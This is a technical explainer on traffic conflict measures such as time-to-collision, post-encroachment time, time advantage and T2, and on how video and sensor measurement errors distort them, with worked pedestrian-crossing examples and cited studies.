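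Some evidence suggests that people find encounters with low minimum values dangerous or unpleasant. In Jafari and Liu (2024), *Perceived Time To Collision as Public Space Users’ Discomfort Metric*, ten pairs of volunteers, one on an e-scooter and one on foot, passed each other in a marked strip 3 metres wide. Each pair did this ten times head-on and ten times with the rider overtaking. The researchers divided the distance between the two people by the rate at which it was shrinking, which gives a value even when nobody is on a collision course. The lowest value in a trial correlated strongly with the discomfort participants reported.

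The typical lowest value was 0.52 seconds head-on and 1.24 seconds when overtaking. Jafari and Liu suggest that riders leave more time for a pedestrian who cannot see them coming, but the geometry alone could account for the difference. When two people pass on straight parallel lines, the lowest value of this measure is twice the sideways distance between them divided by their relative speed. A rider at 3.5 metres per second who passes 1.3 metres to the side of a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second therefore produces 0.53 seconds head-on and 1.24 seconds when overtaking.

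### The value when somebody reacts

In 1977 Hydén proposed using the TTC at the moment one of the road users begins evasive action, and called it time to accident. In the braking example it is 2.0 seconds. It describes how late the reaction came and does not depend on what the driver or pedestrian does afterwards. The polite driver and the emergency driver have the same minimum TTC, but their times to accident are 2.70 and 1.41 seconds.

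The severity of a conflict depends on speed as well as time to accident. A driver who starts braking at speed *v* with time to accident *T* has a distance of *vT* in which to stop, and so needs a deceleration of at least *v*/(2*T*). With 2.0 seconds left, that is 2.1 metres per second squared at 30 km/h and 3.5 at 50 km/h. The Swedish conflict technique therefore rates the same time to accident as more severe at a higher speed.

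Drivers do not fully compensate for higher speed when choosing when to brake. Van der Horst, in *Time-to-collision as a measure for critical behaviour in traffic*, asked drivers approaching a stationary object to start braking at the last moment they thought they could still stop. If they had all braked at the same constant rate, TTC at the start of braking would have risen in proportion to speed. It rose by less than that, so the faster drivers had to brake harder to stop in time.

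Time to accident is useful for studying attention because it separates a late reaction from the braking that follows. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a driving simulator to compare people who drove themselves with people supervising a system that steered and controlled speed. When a pedestrian emerged from the left or right, the people driving themselves reacted at a higher TTC. Minimum TTC would have combined the delay in reacting with how hard each person braked afterwards.

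The pedestrian may also be the one who reacts. In the virtual reality experiments of *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*, the vehicle reached the planned collision point about 2.2 seconds after the danger appeared. Pedestrians took about half a second to notice the vehicle and another 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to start moving. This left them about 1.4 seconds on average to get out of the way, with wide variation between trials.

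Johnsson and Laureshyn prefer time to accident over minimum TTC, partly because it describes a situation that could still have ended in a crash. They also cite an experiment in which Kruysse (1991) showed people videos of conflicts, split into the beginning, the culmination and the resolution. Both traffic professionals and lay viewers could predict the final severity score from the beginning alone, and the later parts hardly changed their opinion.

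Most researchers still use minimum TTC, for reasons that Johnsson and Laureshyn call purely pragmatic. Software can easily find the lowest TTC in a series, but it cannot easily detect when someone started to avoid a collision. A driver may lift off the accelerator before braking, and a pedestrian may slow down to look at a phone. If both road users react, the analyst must also decide whose reaction counts.

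Johnsson and Laureshyn's software marks the start of an evasive action as the moment when a road user's movement no longer resembles that of any undisturbed person at the site. They compared its timings with those of four experienced observers for 29 encounters between turning vehicles and cyclists in Spain, all with clear evasive actions. The software was 0.1 seconds early on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the observers, and in one case it was 2.3 seconds early.

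Detecting the reaction too early makes the encounter look much safer, while detecting it too late changes the time to accident less. If the pedestrian in the braking example had already been standing there, software that placed the reaction 0.8 seconds too early would report a time to accident of 2.8 seconds instead of 2.0. If it placed the reaction 0.8 seconds too late, it would report 1.95, because braking slows the fall in time-to-collision.

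The software often could not produce a time to accident. It found an evasive action combined with a possible collision course in only 48 (34%) of the 142 conflicts that observers had identified at the Spanish site, and in 15% of ordinary encounters. In most of the remaining conflicts, the road users had adjusted before the software predicted any chance of a collision.

### Duration and depth

Collision course time is the total time that the two road users are on a collision course during an encounter. In the braking example it is 2.5 seconds, from the moment the pedestrian stops in the car's path until the car is stationary. The name is not standard, and none of the 43 measures in Westhofen's catalogue has it. Researchers more often count only the time when TTC is below a threshold.

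That narrower measure is time exposed time-to-collision (TET). According to Johnsson, Minderhoud and Bovy proposed it in 2001 together with time integrated time-to-collision (TIT), which also reflects how far TTC falls below the threshold. For a threshold *τ*,

TET = total time during which TTC ≤ *τ*

TIT = ∫ (*τ* − TTC) d*t*, taken over the same time

On a graph of TTC against time, TET is the width of the part of the curve below the threshold, and TIT is the area between that part and the threshold line. TIT is in seconds squared because it multiplies a duration by a shortfall, both in seconds. As the threshold rises, TET approaches collision course time.

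In the example, the car's TTC is below a threshold of 2.5 seconds from the start until the car slows to 3.7 metres per second, so TET is 1.58 seconds. TIT is about 0.72 seconds squared. Dividing TIT by TET gives the average amount by which TTC was below the threshold during that time, 0.46 seconds.

Both results depend heavily on the threshold. At 2.0 seconds, TET falls to 1.0 second and TIT to 0.04 seconds squared, a seventeenth of its previous value. At 1.5 seconds, both are zero. Westhofen found no established target values for either measure, so researchers need to justify their choice of threshold and ideally report results for several thresholds.

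TET measures only how long TTC stays below the threshold, so a TTC of 0.3 seconds counts the same as one of 2.4 seconds. Westhofen therefore rates TIT as the more valid measure of how critical an encounter was. But TIT can give the same score to a brief, very close call and a long, mild one. Half a second with TTC 1.5 seconds below the threshold adds as much as three seconds with TTC 0.25 seconds below it.

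The table below gives all five summaries for each encounter described so far. In each encounter, the collision course begins when the driver starts braking. The threshold for TET and TIT is 2.5 seconds.

| Approach speed, braking, final gap | Time to accident | Minimum TTC | Collision course time | TET | TIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h, 4 m/s², 7.5 m | 2.00 s | 1.94 s | 2.50 s | 1.58 s | 0.72 s² |
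| 30 km/h, 4 m/s², 7.5 m | 1.94 s | 1.94 s | 2.08 s | 1.16 s | 0.50 s² |
| 50 km/h, 4 m/s², 7.5 m | 2.28 s | 1.94 s | 3.47 s | 2.55 s | 1.09 s² |
| 36 km/h, 2 m/s², 2 m (polite stop) | 2.70 s | 1.41 s | 5.00 s | 4.12 s | 2.81 s² |
| 36 km/h, 7 m/s², 7 m (emergency stop) | 1.41 s | 1.41 s | 1.43 s | 0.99 s | 0.83 s² |

The three measures that include duration distinguish the 50 km/h approach from the 30 km/h one, because a faster car takes longer to stop at the same braking rate. But by these measures, the polite stop is much worse than the emergency stop, because gentle braking takes longer and all of that time counts as danger. The polite stop's TET is four times as long and its TIT more than three times as large. Only time to accident shows that the emergency stop is the more urgent of the two, but it makes the 50 km/h approach look safer than the 30 km/h one unless the analyst also considers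 speed.

Very slow movement distorts the measures similarly. If a car creeps towards a standing pedestrian at 1 metre per second from 2.5 metres away and stops half a metre short, its minimum TTC is about 0.5 seconds, its TET about 2 seconds and its TIT about 2 seconds squared. All three are worse than in the main example, even though a driver braking hard at that speed can stop within a few centimetres.

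Totals over time also depend on when the collision course begins. If the pedestrian in the main example had already been standing in the road when the car was 50 metres away, collision course time would be 5.5 seconds instead of 2.5. TET would rise to 2.08 seconds and TIT to 0.85 seconds squared, but minimum TTC and time to accident would stay the same. A camera that covered only the last 20 metres would not record the extra three seconds.

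Adding up risk over time can give a badly misleading result. In *Microscopic risk assessment of highway weaving sections*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used drones to track 12,256 vehicles through seven stretches of motorway where traffic joins and leaves. They scored each vehicle's risk at every moment, based on its acceleration and how abruptly that changed, and added up the scores. The total was almost entirely a measure of how long the vehicle took to pass through, with a correlation of 0.989. Vehicles that entered faster had lower totals but more risk per second. This score did not use TTC, but any total over time has the same weakness.

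Huang and colleagues also measured "time spent in conflict", which is TET under another name, with thresholds of 3 and 1.5 seconds. They reported it in seconds and as a share of the time each vehicle spent on the stretch. Westhofen notes that analysts can likewise divide TET by the duration of the encounter. This adjusts for how long the encounter lasted, but a long, harmless approach then lowers the result even if the encounter included a dangerous moment. In the main example, TTC is below 2.5 seconds for 63% of the collision course, but for only 38% if the approach from 50 metres is included.

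### One bad frame

Minimum TTC depends on a single frame, so one measurement error can determine the result for the whole encounter. Suppose a camera records the braking example at 15 frames per second, and the tracking software places the car 20 centimetres too far forward 0.6 seconds after braking begins. If the software computes speed from the distance between successive frames without smoothing, the error adds 3 metres per second to its speed estimate. TTC in that frame is then 1.37 seconds instead of 1.94, so an ordinary encounter counts as a conflict under a 1.5-second threshold.

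In the next frame the car is back in its correct position, so its computed speed is 3 metres per second too low and TTC jumps to about 3.3 seconds. This second error does not affect minimum TTC, which is the lowest value in the encounter. Random errors therefore push minimum TTC downwards rather than cancelling out, and encounters with more frames have more chances of a low outlier.

The same mistake affects TET and TIT less. It shortens TET by one frame, or 0.07 seconds, and leaves TIT almost unchanged, because the area gained in one frame is lost in the next. For this reason, Westhofen rates both as more reliable than TTC alone.

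Some analysts replace the minimum with a low percentile, such as the value that TTC stays below for 15% of the encounter. In the braking example this is 1.95 seconds, almost the same as the true minimum, and one bad frame hardly changes it. But a low percentile can also miss a real danger that lasts only a few frames. A pedestrian who steps out just in front of a car and jumps straight back may be on a collision course for less than half a second. If the software also records a long, harmless approach, those frames may be too small a share of the encounter to have much effect on the percentile.

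None of these summaries can describe a near miss without a collision course. For the pedestrian who passes 7 centimetres behind a moving car, minimum TTC and time to accident are undefined, and the other three measures are zero.

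## How are post-encroachment time and predicted margins computed?

Post-encroachment time (PET) gives a value to near misses in which the road users were never on a collision course. It is the time between the first road user leaving the conflict area, which is the patch of road that both pass over, and the second entering it:

PET = time the second road user enters − time the first road user leaves

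In the earlier example of a car travelling at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second, the car's rear clears the pedestrian's path after 2.48 seconds, and the pedestrian enters the car's path after 2.56 seconds. PET is therefore 0.08 seconds. If the pedestrian walked at 0.5 metres per second, PET would be 2.12 seconds. Time-to-collision (TTC) is undefined in both cases, so it does not distinguish the near miss from the pass with the larger margin.

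*Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (Allen, Shin and Cooper, 1978) examined videotaped collisions and conflicts and found that braking alone did not describe a conflict adequately. It evaluated seven other definitions, including PET, and concluded that at least two explained accidents better than braking did. *Experience with Traffic Conflicts in Canada* (Cooper, 1984) describes how PET was measured in the field. Teams of three or four observers, each with a specific task, recorded six types of conflict and timed PET for every event. PET suits field observation because it requires only two times and no speeds or predictions. However, nobody can compute it until the second road user has arrived, so a vehicle cannot use it to decide whether to brake.

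### The choice of conflict area

PET depends on which patch of road the analyst chooses. The table shows five choices for the pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second. The lane is 3 metres wide, with the car in the middle. The grid cell is a 1-metre square that lies across the pedestrian's path, with one edge on the car's centre line.

| Conflict area | Car leaves | Pedestrian enters | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
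| Crossing point, with each road user reduced to a centre point | 2.23 s | 3.89 s | 1.66 s |
| Crossing point, with full bodies | 2.45 s | 3.56 s | 1.11 s |
| Overlap of the strips that the two footprints cover | 2.48 s | 2.56 s | 0.08 s |
| Grid cell | 2.50 s | 2.44 s | undefined |
| Full width of the lane | 2.48 s | 1.89 s | undefined |

When the calculation uses centre points, the pedestrian seems to have more than a second and a half to spare, although the actual clearance was 7 centimetres. This calculation leaves out the rear half of the car and includes the time the pedestrian takes to walk another 1.2 metres, from the edge of the car's path to its middle.

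Larger areas have the opposite effect. Some software divides the road into a grid and records when each road user occupies each cell. The cell in the example extends 10 centimetres beyond the side of the car, so the pedestrian enters it before the car has left. Westhofen treats PET as undefined when both road users are in the conflict area at once. Software that subtracts the car's exit time from the pedestrian's entry time would return −0.06 seconds for the grid cell and −0.59 seconds for the lane.

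A lane is easy to mark on a video, and using it does not require knowing each car's size, but two road users can be in it together without touching. In the example, the car and the pedestrian would be in the lane together at any walking speed between about 0.69 and 2.69 metres per second, but would collide only between 0.93 and 2.39. For the same reason, a PET of zero does not always indicate a crash, as Westhofen notes. When PET is measured over the full width of the lane, zero can mean that a pedestrian stepped off one side just as the car reached the crossing. Zero means that the two bodies just touched at a corner if PET is measured from full footprints on straight paths at right angles.

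*Effect of signal timing on vehicles' near misses at intersections* (Islam, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) compared vehicles' centre points with their full footprints, using an hour of drone video of 4,871 vehicles passing through a large intersection in Florida. Three times a second, software checked whether a vehicle overlapped a place that another vehicle had occupied earlier. Each earlier position of the leading vehicle served as its own conflict area, so each pair of vehicles had a series of PET values, and the researchers kept the lowest.

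Using footprints instead of centre points raised the number of vehicle pairs with a minimum PET below 1 second from 141 to 717, about five times as many, but raised the number below 3 seconds by only 20%, from 3,637 to 4,365. Geometry partly explains the difference. When one 4.5-metre car follows another at 10 metres per second, centre points add 0.45 seconds to PET because they ignore the rear half of the leader and the front half of the follower. That matters far more for a true PET of 0.8 seconds than for one of 2 seconds. The study included no pedestrians. In the crossing example, centre points add 1.59 seconds even though a pedestrian's body is short, because a slow walker takes a long time to cover half the width of a car.

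### When the driver stops and moves off again

A long PET does not always mean that the approach was safe. Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 metres per second, and the car would hit them after 1.97 seconds if it didn't brake. The driver looks up late and starts braking after 1.2 seconds, when the front of the car is 7.7 metres from the pedestrian's path. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops 0.56 metres short of the path, with a minimum TTC of 0.40 seconds.

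The pedestrian leaves the car's path 3.36 seconds into the encounter. The driver, who is shaken, waits until 6 seconds, then pulls away at 2 metres per second squared and reaches the pedestrian's path at 6.75 seconds, so PET is 3.4 seconds. If the driver had pulled away as soon as the path was clear, PET would have been 0.75 seconds for the same emergency stop. The difference comes entirely from how long the driver waited after the path cleared.

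Westhofen lists this as a reason why PET can miss dangerous encounters, but considers a low PET unlikely in a harmless encounter. The second claim is less convincing at walking pace. If a driver gives way, rolls forward at 1 metre per second and enters the pedestrian's path half a second after the pedestrian has left it, PET is 0.5 seconds, although the car could have stopped almost at once.

Some evasive actions leave PET undefined. A pedestrian who steps out, sees the car and jumps back before reaching its path never enters the conflict area, and neither does a driver who swerves around the place where the paths would have crossed. PET is also undefined if the first road user stops inside the conflict area and does not leave it. An analyst who counts only low PETs will miss these encounters, some of which may be among the most dangerous at the site.

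### Which road user passes first

PET is normally positive whether the car or the pedestrian passes first, so equal values can describe very different situations. If the pedestrian in the example walks at 0.8 metres per second, the car passes first and PET is 0.4 seconds. PET is also 0.4 seconds if the pedestrian runs at 3 metres per second, although the pedestrian then passes first.

When the runner leaves the car's path, the front of the car is 4 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. If the runner had stumbled, the driver could not have stopped in time. The slow walker is about 30 centimetres from the car's path when the rear of the car passes, and a stumble would only have increased that distance. The slow walker's risk is setting off too soon and walking into the side of the car.

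A driver who slows down adds to the margin when the pedestrian is ahead, but can remove it when the car is ahead. If the car in the example travelled at 9.6 metres per second instead of 10, it would still be in the way when the pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second arrived.

People who wait for a car to pass often start walking as soon as it is gone, so a low PET with the car first may result from an ordinary, deliberate choice. A low PET with the pedestrian first more often means a moving car came close to someone in front of it. Studies that count the two together cannot show which one a new crossing design reduced.

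### Gap time and encroachment time

Two related measures use the same entry and exit times. Encroachment time is how long one road user occupies the conflict area:

encroachment time = time of leaving − time of entering

Encroachment time is 0.51 seconds for the car in the example and 2.67 seconds for the pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second. It does not account for the other road user, so a person crossing slowly on an empty road has a high value. Westhofen rates its validity as low for this reason and adds that repeated measurements on different days varied widely. It is still useful as a component of other measures because it measures how long a pedestrian needs the road to stay clear.

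Gap time, as Johnsson defines it, runs from one entry to the next:

gap time = time the second road user enters − time the first road user enters

Gap time equals the first road user's encroachment time plus PET. For the pedestrian at 0.9 metres per second, that is 0.51 + 0.08 = 0.59 seconds. When the first road user is slow, gap time can be long even though PET is short. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 1.71 seconds to cross the car's path. If the car arrives 1.8 seconds after the pedestrian entered, the gap time is 1.8 seconds but PET is only 0.09 seconds.

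Westhofen describes gap time differently, as a partly predicted version of PET. The analyst measures when the first road user left and predicts when the second would have arrived at constant velocity. In the emergency stop, the pedestrian left the car's path at 3.36 seconds. At its velocity when braking began, the car would have arrived at 1.97 seconds, 1.39 seconds before the pedestrian was clear, so the gap time is −1.39 seconds. This version reflects how dangerous the approach was, which the PET of 3.4 seconds does not. Since the two definitions can differ by several seconds for one encounter, a reported gap time is hard to interpret unless the study gives its formula.

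### Time advantage and T2

Time advantage is the PET predicted at a given moment if both road users keep their paths and speeds. Hansson proposed it in 1975, three years before PET. An analyst can compute it for every video frame, and a vehicle can compute it while driving. If neither road user changes speed or direction, time advantage stays constant and equals PET.

Westhofen gives a general formula for predicted PET, of which time advantage is the constant-velocity case:

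predicted PET(*t*) = the smallest |*t*₁ − *t*₂| for which *p*₁(*t* + *t*₁) = *p*₂(*t* + *t*₂)

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times that the two road users need to reach the place where their predicted paths meet. If the paths never meet, the value is infinite. Because the formula treats road users as points, it can give a comfortable margin even when they would collide, such as 1.5 seconds for the pedestrian walking at 1.0 metre per second. If the analyst uses footprints instead of points, the margin is the time when the second road user is predicted to enter the area where the paths overlap, minus the time when the first is predicted to leave it.

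A small time advantage is not urgent if the crossing is still far off. Johnsson therefore describes a companion measure, T2, which Laureshyn and colleagues proposed. T2 is the predicted time until the second road user arrives at the conflict area, and it is defined only until the first road user has left. On a collision course, T2 equals TTC.

The table gives the values at the start of the example for different walking speeds, with full footprints:

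| Walking speed | Passes first | TTC | Time advantage | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | car | undefined | 2.12 s | 4.60 s |
| 0.7 m/s | car | undefined | 0.81 s | 3.29 s |
| 0.9 m/s | car | undefined | 0.08 s | 2.56 s |
| 1.0 m/s | collision | 2.30 s | none | 2.30 s |
| 1.4 m/s | collision | 1.97 s | none | 1.97 s |
| 2.4 m/s | pedestrian | undefined | 0.01 s | 1.97 s |
| 3.0 m/s | pedestrian | undefined | 0.40 s | 1.97 s |

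T2 declines smoothly as the pedestrian's speed rises from 0.9 to 1.0 metre per second, the range in which TTC suddenly becomes defined, so a small error in measured speed has little effect on T2. But T2 is 1.97 seconds both for the pedestrian whom the car hits and for the runner who gets clear, so it has to be read alongside the time advantage.

How long a driver waits after stopping affects PET but not T2. In the emergency stop, the lowest T2 is 0.40 seconds, the same as the minimum TTC.

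Another way to take distance into account is to multiply the predicted PET by the sum of the two arrival times. If the road users are due in 2.0 and 2.5 seconds, the result is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 seconds squared. If they are due in 8.0 and 8.5 seconds, the result is 8.25 seconds squared. The distant crossing sensibly counts as less critical, because either road user has plenty of time to change speed. Westhofen found no empirical study of whether predicted PET in any of these forms identifies dangerous encounters.

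Some researchers keep the sign of a predicted PET to show who is expected to arrive first. Mullakkal Babu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway*, predicted PET at every time step for cars changing lanes on a motorway. They considered negative values undesirable when several vehicles are involved, because a negative risk could cancel out a positive one. Averaging signed margins causes the same problem at a pedestrian crossing. If one pedestrian passes half a second ahead of a car and another half a second behind one, the average is zero, even though both margins were half a second. It is safer to report the size of the margin and the order of passing separately.

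### Improved time advantage

A recent variant keeps the sign and ignores moments when the crossing is still far off. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, used it in a virtual reality experiment and credit it to Sheng and colleagues (2025). It has three steps:

1. time advantage = (vehicle's distance ÷ its speed) − (pedestrian's distance ÷ walking speed)
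2. T2 = the larger of those two arrival times
3. improved time advantage = the lowest time advantage among all moments when T2 is between 0 and 2.5 seconds

Both distances are measured to the edge of the conflict area. The value is positive when the pedestrian is predicted to arrive first, and Ye and colleagues interpret a larger value as a larger safety margin. They call the 2.5 seconds a minimum safety time, but the formula uses it only to select which moments to include, not to require that the road users be 2.5 seconds apart. The limit also excludes moments when a pedestrian is standing still, as pedestrians often do at the kerb. Their predicted arrival time is then infinite, which would make the time advantage infinitely negative.

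The formula subtracts one arrival time from the other, so it is closer to a predicted gap time than to a predicted PET. In the example, the pedestrian crossing at 2.4 metres per second has an improved time advantage of 1.97 − 0.96 = 1.01 seconds. That pedestrian takes 1 second to cross the car's path, so they clear it 0.01 seconds before the car arrives. The pedestrian crossing at 1.4 metres per second has a positive value of 0.33 seconds, even though the car would hit them.

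The improved time advantage also ranks pedestrians in the wrong order when the car passes first. It is −0.59 seconds for a pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second and −1.32 seconds for one walking at 0.7. The slower pedestrian's lower score suggests more danger, even though their PET is ten times as long. The measure is therefore easiest to interpret when all the pedestrians being compared cross ahead of the vehicle and take about the same time to get clear.

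### The safety margin of a crossing pedestrian

Studies of how pedestrians choose gaps in traffic often start from the moment someone decides to cross. The safety margin is the time that would be left over if the driver did nothing:

safety margin = time until the car arrives − delay before stepping off − time the pedestrian needs to get clear

Suppose a pedestrian accepts a gap when the car is 50 metres from their path and travelling at 10 metres per second. The car will arrive in 5.0 seconds. The pedestrian hesitates for 0.5 seconds and then takes 3.36 seconds to walk 4.7 metres at 1.4 metres per second, which leaves a margin of 1.14 seconds. If the analyst requires the pedestrian to clear the whole 3-metre lane instead of just the car's path, the margin falls to 0.71 seconds. An older pedestrian who walks the same 4.7 metres at 0.9 metres per second would have a margin of −0.72 seconds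 and would depend on the driver slowing down.

The safety margin and PET are equal if the driver keeps a steady speed. Braking makes PET longer, and the difference is the time the driver added. If the older pedestrian crosses with a PET of 1.5 seconds, the driver must have added 2.22 seconds, but PET alone would make the pedestrian's decision to cross look sound.

Researchers do not always separate predicted margins from observed ones. In *Driving With Hemianopia X*, Xu, Baliutaviciute and colleagues (2022) tested 16 drivers who had lost half their field of vision and 16 with normal vision in a driving simulator. As the driver entered an intersection, a pedestrian standing 6 metres from the potential collision point ran across the road at 3.85 metres per second. The researchers used the term post-encroachment time for a predicted margin, which they calculated for every frame until the car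 had passed. They classed the driver's response as unsafe if this value was ever below 1 second.

A value computed before the car passes relies on a prediction, so it is a form of time advantage rather than an observed PET. By this measure, drivers with partial vision responded unsafely to 23.8% of pedestrians who came from their blind side and 14.2% of those from the other side, compared with 7.1% for drivers with normal vision. A driver who braked late and then waited would count as unsafe here but could have an observed PET of several seconds. These percentages therefore can't be compared with the share of observed PETs below 1 second at a real crossing.

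### What each measure requires

The last column of this table shows the result for the pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second, calculated with full footprints. The safety margin is calculated as if the pedestrian sets off at once, and it is negative because the car arrives long before the pedestrian could get clear.

| Measure | Observed or predicted | Needs a collision course | Needs crossing paths | Example |
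|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | predicted | yes | no | undefined |
| PET | observed | no | yes | 0.08 s |
| Encroachment time | observed | no | yes, but times only one road user | 0.51 s (car) |
| Gap time | observed (Johnsson) or partly predicted (Westhofen) | no | yes | 0.59 s (Johnsson) |
| Time advantage | predicted | no | yes | 0.08 s |
| T2 | predicted | no | yes | 2.56 s |
| Improved time advantage | predicted | no | yes | −0.59 s |
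| Pedestrian safety margin | predicted when the pedestrian sets off | no | yes | −3.25 s |

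## How much do data and measurement errors change the result?

The examples so far used exact positions and speeds. In real traffic, analysts estimate these from camera images or laser reflections, and errors in the estimates affect both time-to-collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET). The same error can change TTC only slightly or make it undefined, depending on which road user it affects.

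### From video to indicator

Avignone, Bassani and colleagues, in *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians*, filmed a zebra crossing near an Italian hospital from a pole 10.8 metres high. They computed TTC in six steps:

1. Software corrected the distortion of the wide-angle lens.
2. A neural network detected the road users in each frame, at 30 frames per second, and a tracking program linked each one's detections over time.
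3. The researchers converted image positions into road coordinates. They used the point between a pedestrian's feet and the centre of a vehicle's front number plate.
4. They averaged positions over 30 frames, or one second, to reduce jitter.
5. They gave each vehicle a standard footprint, 4.5 metres long for a car and 12.2 for a bus, and treated the pedestrian as a point.
6. They computed TTC for every frame.

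The feet matter because of the third step. Suppose a camera 10 metres up films a pedestrian 30 metres away. If the software uses the middle of the body, 0.85 metres above the ground, it places the pedestrian 2.8 metres too far from the camera. From a drone at 100 metres, the error would be only 0.26 metres. *Video Data* therefore recommends a high view, ideally from directly above, and says the problem is smaller for cars than for pedestrians because cars are low for their size. Even a well-placed camera needs calibration, which means matching points in the image to known points on the road. *How Accurately Can We Measure from Video?* (Laureshyn and Nilsson, 2018) stresses that the accuracy of positions depends greatly on calibration.

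Smoothing position data removes jitter but also blurs sudden movements. If each position is averaged over the previous second, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at 1.4 metres per second appears to speed up gradually. Half a second after the first step, the computed speed is only 0.7 metres per second, so the analysis may detect a collision course late or miss it.

Avignone and colleagues checked their speed measurements against the sensors of an automated shuttle that used the crossing, and found an average error of 0.92 km/h (0.26 m/s). That is a good result for a vehicle, but they did not check pedestrian speeds, for which the same error would be almost a fifth of walking speed.

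### What each source of data misses

Salah and colleagues compare roadside cameras, lidar and drones. The table adds sensors on vehicles and simulated traffic.

| Source | Main advantage | Encounters it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | cheap, can record for weeks | in darkness or glare, outside the picture, behind vehicles or barriers |
| Roadside lidar | measures distance directly, even in the dark | beyond about 100 metres, behind large vehicles, in heavy rain, fog or snow |
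| Drone | view from above hides little | outside its short flights, in strong wind or bad weather |
| Sensors on a vehicle | follow the vehicle along its whole route | away from that vehicle, behind parked cars, or with people the system fails to detect |
| Simulator or virtual reality | exact positions, and no one gets hurt | any that the researchers did not design |

For automated vehicles, the most troubling gap in the data is the pedestrians the vehicle fails to detect. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that bad weather and hidden objects can cause errors and delays in detection. If a car's log contains only what its own system detected, an undetected pedestrian produces no TTC, however close the car came. An independent roadside sensor could record that encounter.

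Simulations give exact positions, but simulated road users may not behave like real ones. *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool* (Kondyli, Schrock and Tousif, 2023) cites a comparison by Razmpa of PETs between bicycles and turning vehicles. PETs from a driving simulator with a person at the wheel did not differ significantly from those at a real intersection, but PETs from computer-generated traffic did. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a dataset and simulator for testing automated driving software. Its simulated vehicles can react to the tested car, but its pedestrians repeat their recorded movements because the researchers considered pedestrian behaviour too hard to model. A low TTC in such a test may therefore come from a pedestrian who walks on where a real person would have stopped.

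Radio tags avoid the problems of cameras but require volunteers to wear them. Fakhoury and Ismail (2023), in *Ultra-Wideband-Based Time Occupancy Analysis for Safety Studies*, measured how long a tag stayed inside a marked zone. The average error was 0.06 seconds with one tag and 0.43 seconds with two, because the tags' signals interfered with each other. The larger error applies to PET, which always involves two road users.

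### An error of 0.3 metres and 0.5 metres per second

Take the car travelling at 10 metres per second and the pedestrian walking at 1.4, with a true TTC of 1.97 seconds. If the software places the car 0.3 metres too close and measures its speed as 10.5 metres per second, TTC comes out at 1.85 seconds. If both errors go the other way, it is 2.11 seconds. For a car that reaches the pedestrian's path first, the change is roughly

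change in TTC ≈ (distance error + TTC × speed error) ÷ speed

The speed error contributes 0.10 of the 0.13 seconds. Because the formula divides by speed, the same errors change TTC more for slow vehicles. A turning car 6 metres from a standing pedestrian at 3 metres per second also has a TTC of about 2 seconds, but the computed value could be from 1.63 to 2.52 seconds.

In the earlier walking-speed examples, overestimating the pedestrian's speed by 0.5 metres per second leaves TTC unchanged, while underestimating it by the same amount makes TTC undefined.

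The pedestrian who walks at 0.7 metres per second passes behind the car with a PET of 0.81 seconds. An error of 0.3 metres in the position of the car's rear changes PET by only 0.03 seconds, because the car is moving fast. The same error in the pedestrian's position changes it by 0.43 seconds. Together, the two errors could put the measured PET anywhere from 0.35 to 1.26 seconds, so it could fall on either side of a 1-second threshold.

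A speed error does not affect PET, but it can make predicted PET badly wrong. If the software used a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second instead of 0.7, it would predict a collision, and if it used 0.2, it would predict a margin of 9 seconds.

Kidambi, Wishart and colleagues, in *The Effects of Measurement Uncertainty and Error on Operational Safety Assessment*, used simulated driving and found that measurement errors are especially important near thresholds. Random errors usually raise a conflict count, because mild encounters usually outnumber serious ones. Suppose 100 encounters have a PET below 2 seconds and 400 have a PET just above it. If errors move a tenth of each group across the threshold, 40 enter the count and 10 leave it, so the count rises from 100 to 130.

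### A commercial system in Kansas

Kondyli and colleagues tested a commercial tool from Transoft Solutions that computes TTC and PET from traffic camera video. They supplied two weeks of weekday video (120 hours) from two signalised intersections in Overland Park, Kansas, recorded in February and March 2021. They checked about 10% of the events with reported values up to 5 seconds by stepping through the video frame by frame. The table gives the average absolute difference between the tool's value and the hand-timed one, with the number of events in brackets.

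| Reported value | Conditions | PET | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | rain, peak hours | 0.37 s (16) | 0.23 s (12) |
| 0–2 s | sun, peak hours | 0.33 s (51) | 0.24 s (39) |
| 0–2 s | sun, off-peak | 0.25 s (33) | 0.25 s (23) |
| 2–3 s | rain, peak hours | 0.36 s (22) | 0.40 s (14) |
| 2–3 s | sun, peak hours | 0.35 s (214) | 0.31 s (58) |
| 2–3 s | sun, off-peak | 0.32 s (163) | 0.31 s (54) |
| 3–5 s | rain, peak hours | 0.27 s (34) | 0.17 s (14) |
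| 3–5 s | sun, peak hours | 0.27 s (373) | 0.21 s (54) |
| 3–5 s | sun, off-peak | 0.27 s (260) | 0.17 s (52) |

For PETs under 2 seconds, the errors were 17% to 28% of the true value. They were largest in rain, perhaps because of drops on the lens, but the rainy sample was very small. The site mattered about as much as the weather. In sunny peak hours, the average error was 0.36 seconds at one intersection and 0.26 seconds at the other, where the camera had a wider view.

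Nearly all the PET errors were overestimates. For PETs under 2 seconds, the tool's average was 0.25 to 0.37 seconds too long, which matches the average size of the errors. Kondyli and colleagues attribute this to the software's difficulty in locating front and rear bumpers. If the software makes vehicles too short, the first vehicle seems to leave early and the second seems to arrive late. At 10 metres per second, an error of 0.33 seconds corresponds to 3.3 metres of missing length across the two vehicles.

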